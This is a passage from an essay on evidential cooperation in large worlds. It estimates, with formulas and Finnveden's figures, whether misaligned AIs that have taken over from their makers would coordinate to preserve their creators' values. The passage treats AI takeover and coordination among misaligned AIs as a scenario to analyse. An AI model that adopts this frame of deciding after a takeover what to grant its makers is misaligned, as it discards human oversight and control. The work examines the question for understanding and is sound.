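If all the correlated AIs share the main goal, cooperation changes nothing and w must again be greater than c. If M is large, the condition is close to w > sc. A weight of one trillionth would then justify a month's delay only if fewer than about 6% of the correlated AIs shared the main goal. So cooperation helps much only if the AIs reason alike and share a slight concern for the weak, but otherwise have very different goals. That could happen if good reasoning tends to converge and goals don't, but DiGiovanni and Buhler give good reasons to doubt it.

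Finnveden's own estimate makes room for this problem. It uses the ratio r of how much one's choice influences civilizations with different values to how much it influences those with the same values, in the sense of providing evidence about them. If f is the average overlap in values, a benefit to a random civilization is worth

f + r(1 − f)

times as much as a benefit to one's own values. With an f of 18% and Finnveden's guess of one third for r, this is about 45%, or two and a half times what it would be without ECL. If r were zero, ECL would add nothing. Finnveden wrote that he felt "pretty clueless" about r, and after more thought he expected to find an increase of between 1.5 and 10 times. These figures are for humans choosing whether to help other evolved species. He considers the case for cooperation between humans and misaligned AIs weaker, because their minds and situations differ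 more. By the same reasoning, AIs might be more closely correlated with one another than with any evolved species.

An AI might also consider only what its choices cause, in which case distant agents it can't affect would give it no reason to do anything. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* argues that this way of choosing leads to bad decisions, and gives an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. A slip of paper says that the past has caused you to take the second of two bets. The first bet wins $10 if the slip is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if the slip is true and loses $10 if it is false. You can't change the past, and the first bet pays more in either case, so causal reasoning seems to recommend it. But if you take the first bet, the slip is false and you lose $1, while if you take the second, the slip is true and you win $1. This is a good reason not to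 be certain of causal reasoning, though a superintelligence might handle such cases differently.

According to the same collection, agents with different options may not agree on what counts as cooperating. It mentions an unpublished argument that this makes ECL irrelevant, but suggests that the agents could all commit to benefiting their partners' values in general. This is less of a problem for AIs that have just taken over, since they all face nearly the same choice about their makers.

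Another difficulty is that outcomes are hard to compare in an infinite universe. If infinitely many copies of an agent each gain $1, the total is infinite, and it is no larger if they each gain $2. The collection replies that every theory of what to do has this problem, and that several proposed solutions still rank the second outcome higher. The share of an infinite universe that carries creators' values is also hard to define, and makes sense only as an average over larger and larger regions.

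Even if ECL works, it may increase the number of species that survive much more than the share of the universe that carries their values. When evolved civilizations and misaligned AIs cooperate, each side gives resources to the other. Suppose q is 0.5 and each side devotes 1% of its resources to what the other wants. The creators' values gain half a percent of the universe from the AIs and give up half a percent in return, so their share is still 50%. Both sides may be better off, because each can ask for whatever the other can provide most easily. But if only one civilization in a million keeps control of its AI, those civilizations have very little to offer. A larger share for creators' values would then have to come from AIs that cared about them without getting anything in return.
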